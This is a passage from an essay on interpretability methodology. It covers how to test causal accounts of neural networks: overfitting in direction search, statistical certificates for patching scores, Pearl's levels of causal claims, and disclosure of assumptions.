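Searching many directions for the one that scores best inflates its score. Suppose 1,000 candidate directions are all useless, and each produces the predicted answer, out of two possible answers, half the time. On 100 pairs of inputs, a typical candidate would get about 50 right, but the best of the 1,000 would get about 66. On 100 new pairs, that same candidate would get only about 50. DAS considers infinitely many directions, so its score on the training pairs means little by itself.

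New inputs are more informative if they differ from the old ones in a way that matters to the account. For example, earlier causal evidence had suggested that an attention head in Maia-3, another chess network, detected knight forks, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once. The post *fork around and find out part 3 interpreting the knight* tested this reading on positions designed for the purpose, and the reading failed. The head seems to grade all knight moves by how threatening they are, and mostly suppresses quiet, pointless ones. A fork is a very threatening knight move, so both accounts fit the earlier evidence.

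An account can also predict when the network will fail. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) identified the variables that models use to solve five tasks on familiar inputs, then predicted whether answers to unfamiliar inputs would be right by checking whether the models still used those variables. Features with a causal role predicted correctness more reliably than features without one, especially on unfamiliar inputs. This is good evidence that the variables capture something general, since nobody had fitted them to the unfamiliar inputs.

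But prediction does not prove a causal role. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) compared many models trained on two tasks, classifying strings of brackets and forming English questions. Some attention patterns tracked violations of the bracket rules, and models with these patterns tended to follow a hierarchical rule on new inputs. The patterns therefore helped predict how a model would generalise, even though causal tests suggested that they suppressed the hierarchical behaviour.

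Some wrong accounts pass tests on every new input and fail only under a new kind of intervention. In the three-unit network, patching the disputed diagonal between units 1 and 2 succeeds for every pair of inputs. If the output depended only on that diagonal, patching unit 3 would have no effect, because unit 3 is orthogonal to it. But patching unit 3 works just as well. The account that only unit 3 matters also fails, because it predicts that patching the diagonal would have no effect. An account in which the output depends on units 2 and 3 fits both results, but so does the same account in rotated coordinates.

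Bal found a case in a toy network where steering and ablation give conflicting evidence about the same SAE entry. The network stored some pairs of features in opposite directions, with A along $d$ and B along $-d$. An entry pointing along $d$ fires when A is present. When B is present, the entry's coefficient would be negative, so the SAE sets it to zero, and removing the entry has no effect. But subtracting $d$ from the activation still adds B, and for five such pairs this changed the intended feature 143 to 310 times as much as it changed the others. A researcher who had only steered with the entry might therefore call it a detector for B, but ablation would show that it isn't one.

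Patching several sites together serves the same purpose for accounts fitted one site at a time, as in the four-point contrast.

### What a statistical guarantee covers

A good score on new tests can still be luck. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats a patching score as an estimate of an average over a stated population of inputs and interventions. If the score for each test lies between 0 and 1, and the researcher fixes the number of tests $n$ in advance, the estimate is within

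$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the true average with probability at least $1 - \delta$. For a margin of 0.02 with 95% confidence, this requires about 4,600 tests.

This guarantee fails if researchers look at the results as they come in and stop when they seem good enough, as they often do. Asiaee replaces it with a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals, one for each sample size, that all contain the true average at once with the stated probability. One way to construct it is to divide the 5% risk of error among all possible sample sizes, giving the $n$th a share of $6/(\pi^2 n^2)$. These shares add up to one, so the total risk is at most 5% no matter when the researcher stops. A second construction accounts for how much the scores vary and usually needs far fewer tests. If the researcher tests many circuits and reports the best, she also has to divide the risk among the circuits.

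On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, restoring 13 attention heads in a corrupted run recovered an estimated 97.2% of the normal behaviour. The second construction needed 102 tests to certify a recovery of at least 90%, while the first needed 1,875. But restoring only three heads recovered 96.4%, and this circuit passed the same threshold after 110 tests. The certificates for both circuits are valid, but they don't determine which circuit better explains the behaviour.

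The experiments on handwritten digits show this more clearly. Asiaee took a network with 512 units in its second hidden layer, kept 256 of them, and measured how often the reduced network agreed with the original when units were swapped between two images.

| How the units were chosen | Agreement, 10% swapped | Agreement, 50% swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Highest variance | 99.0% | 68.9% |
| At random | 95.4% | 52.1% |

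With 10% of the retained units swapped on average, a random half of the layer received a certificate for at least 90% agreement after 249 tests, even though a random half of the units is not an explanation. With 50% swapped on average, none of the reduced networks reached 90%, so the conclusion depended on how severe the interventions were. Reporting results at several severities would at least make this dependence visible.

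The guarantee also concerns an average, so agreement can be 99% even with complete failure on a rare kind of input. To help find such inputs, Asiaee's method lets researchers concentrate on suspected failures and then reweight the results so that they still estimate the original average. Asiaee is clear that all this makes the score reliable but can't determine whether the proposed parts are the right ones.

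### Matching the claim to the evidence

Joshi and colleagues follow the computer scientist Judea Pearl in sorting claims about networks into three levels. They argue that evidence from one level can't establish a claim at a higher one. Their example is a model that refuses harmful requests.

At the first level, a researcher observes that activations at some layer predict refusal. This supports the claim that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the model represents it there. At the second level, she changes the activations and the refusal rate changes. This shows that the intervention affects refusal under the conditions tested, but not that she has found *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect will hold for new attempts to trick the model. The third level concerns a single case. For example, she might ask whether a particular change to the activations would have made the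 model refuse a harmful request that it answered.

Third-level questions look easier to answer for networks than for people because a researcher can rerun the same prompt with one change, but the researcher must still decide what else to hold fixed. For example, removing the name-copying heads in GPT-2 small may have a much larger effect if the researcher also freezes their backup heads. Joshi and colleagues say that a claim of necessity needs a model of the system that specifies what is held fixed. They leave open when patching answers third-level questions correctly in transformers.

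Their levels distinguish kinds of question, but evidence from the right level may still fit several answers. How precise the answer must be depends on the researcher's purpose. Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering may require only the right subspace, while editing a single piece of knowledge requires the individual directions within it. By this standard, a patch that doesn't distinguish between axes in a plane may be good enough for steering.

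A pilot study compared the language of 186 claims in 50 papers with the evidence behind them. For roughly half, a reader could take the wording to mean more than the evidence supports, for instance when a paper says that a component "encodes" a concept because patching it changed the output. The researchers had to assign common verbs to levels themselves, and they attribute the mismatch to the field's unsettled vocabulary, not to unreliable findings.

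Lin and Liu want papers to disclose what their causal claims assume. They ask researchers to:

1. state in the abstract whether the claim is causal;
2. name the strategy that supports it;
3. list the assumptions in a separate section, with the evidence for each;
4. test each main assumption, or say what finding would count against it;
5. explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed.

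For the indirect-object circuit, the assumptions would include that the circuit contains every relevant pathway, that patching doesn't activate a parallel pathway, and that the logit difference captures the behaviour of interest. The dormant directions that Makelov and colleagues found bear directly on the second assumption. *Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models, for Scientific Discovery* (2026) asks something similar of scientists who use machine learning to propose mechanisms, and adds that the claims should pass tests that can distinguish rival mechanisms.

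Lin and Liu's evidence that papers omit these assumptions is limited. Two people coded 30 papers and found no dedicated section on assumptions in any of them, but they worked from abstracts and basic details such as title and venue, so they could easily have missed one. They also often disagreed about whether a paper had partly disclosed its assumptions. Disclosure is useful regardless of these counts. A list of assumptions doesn't rule out rival interpretations by itself, and it could become a formality, but readers can use it to see which of the following checks a claim still needs.

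| Check | Rival it excludes | Rival it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction of equal length | Any disturbance of this size has the effect | Another meaningful direction has it too |
| Random active SAE entries | Any active entry has the effect | The entry tracks format or a related concept |
| Placebo direction | The chosen alternative concept has the same effect | An alternative that nobody tested |
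| Untrained network | The method gives this result without learning | Another account of the trained network |
| Frozen dictionary | Random dictionary directions score as well | Another trained dictionary |
| Whole-state comparison | The site has the claimed effect only under a selected direction | Another direction with an effect of similar size |
| New inputs | The account fits only the original examples | An arbitrary direction with a reliable effect |
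| New or joint interventions | A mechanism that matches only the original patches | The same mechanism in other coordinates |
| Confidence sequence | The score is due to chance or selective stopping | Any account with an equally high true score |
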